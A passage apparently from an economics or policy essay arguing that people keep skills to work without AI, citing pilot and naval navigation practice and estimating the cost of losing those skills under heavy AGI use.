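Some organisations already make people practise without machines. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. In 2015, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

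The value of keeping people's skills can be roughly estimated from the model of the cost of returning to human workers. For a society in which AGIs did four-fifths of the work, that cost was 0.24 years of output if people had kept their skills and 3.6 years if they had lost them. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year of having to go back, keeping those skills would be worth up to 3.4 per cent of output a year. One hour of practice in a 40-hour week would take 2.5 per cent of working time. People who had moved to other jobs could train for a few weeks a year, as army reservists do, but training beginners would cost much more.

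A requirement to practise working without AI would be less tempting to evade than a ban. *Gradual Disempowerment* observes that the more value a rule sacrifices, the harder people will try to get around it. A hospital that worked without AI for one day a month would keep nearly all of AI's benefits, so it would have little reason to cheat. Practising would still put it at a slight cost disadvantage unless regulators required it of every hospital, as they require every bank to hold capital against possible losses.
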